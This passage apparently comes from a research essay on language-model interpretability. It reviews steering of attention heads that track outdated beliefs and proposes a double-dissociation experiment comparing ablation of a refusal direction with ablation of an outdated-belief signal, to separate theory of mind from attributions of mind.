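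The first group also responds to outdated photographs and to copied variables in computer code. Sahin and colleagues steered 22 of these heads and compared the effects with those of random vectors of the same length. On questions about beliefs, a direction computed from belief stories shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 20.9 logits, one from photograph stories by 23.2, and one from code by 15.6. The model therefore seems to solve this task largely by tracking outdated information of any kind, though Sahin and colleagues note that it may also have mechanisms specific to beliefs. If the tests Kim and colleagues used rely on the same general ability, it's unsurprising that a model's tendency to attribute minds to mountains has little effect on its performance on them.

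An experiment could test for a double dissociation by using both interventions in the same model. One condition would ablate the refusal direction. The other would locate the heads that respond to outdated beliefs and replace their component along the belief direction with its average over stories with outdated and up-to-date beliefs. That component would then no longer distinguish the two kinds of story. Each condition would need control directions that disrupt the model about as much as the intervention does.

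The tasks should differ as little as possible. In each story, a person, a dog or a robot would see an object, then leave before someone moves it. Researchers would ask the model where the character thinks the object is and, separately, how much of a mind the character has. Matching stories would replace the character with a photograph. Researchers would ask the questions about minds in both wordings and include true and false physical claims about the same characters. The table shows the results that would support separate mechanisms for theory of mind and attributions of mind.

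| Measure | Refusal direction ablated | Outdated-belief signal ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Where the character thinks the object is | Unchanged | Less accurate |
| Where the photograph shows the object | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| How much of a mind the character has, in both wordings | Higher | Unchanged |
| Physical claims about the character | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Every claim that performance is unchanged needs an equivalence test, probably with thousands of questions. Stories written from the same template are not fully independent, so researchers would also need many templates. They should report results for each model separately.

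If ablating the outdated-belief signal also lowered ratings of the characters' minds, and ablating the control directions did not, that would be evidence against independence. If refusal ablation raised agreement with false physical claims as much as ratings of minds, refusal would be linked to doubtful claims in general. Sahin and colleagues' results suggest the second row is the most likely to fail, because the same heads also track outdated photographs. In that case, the experiment could still separate attributing minds from tracking outdated information, but it would not isolate theory of mind.
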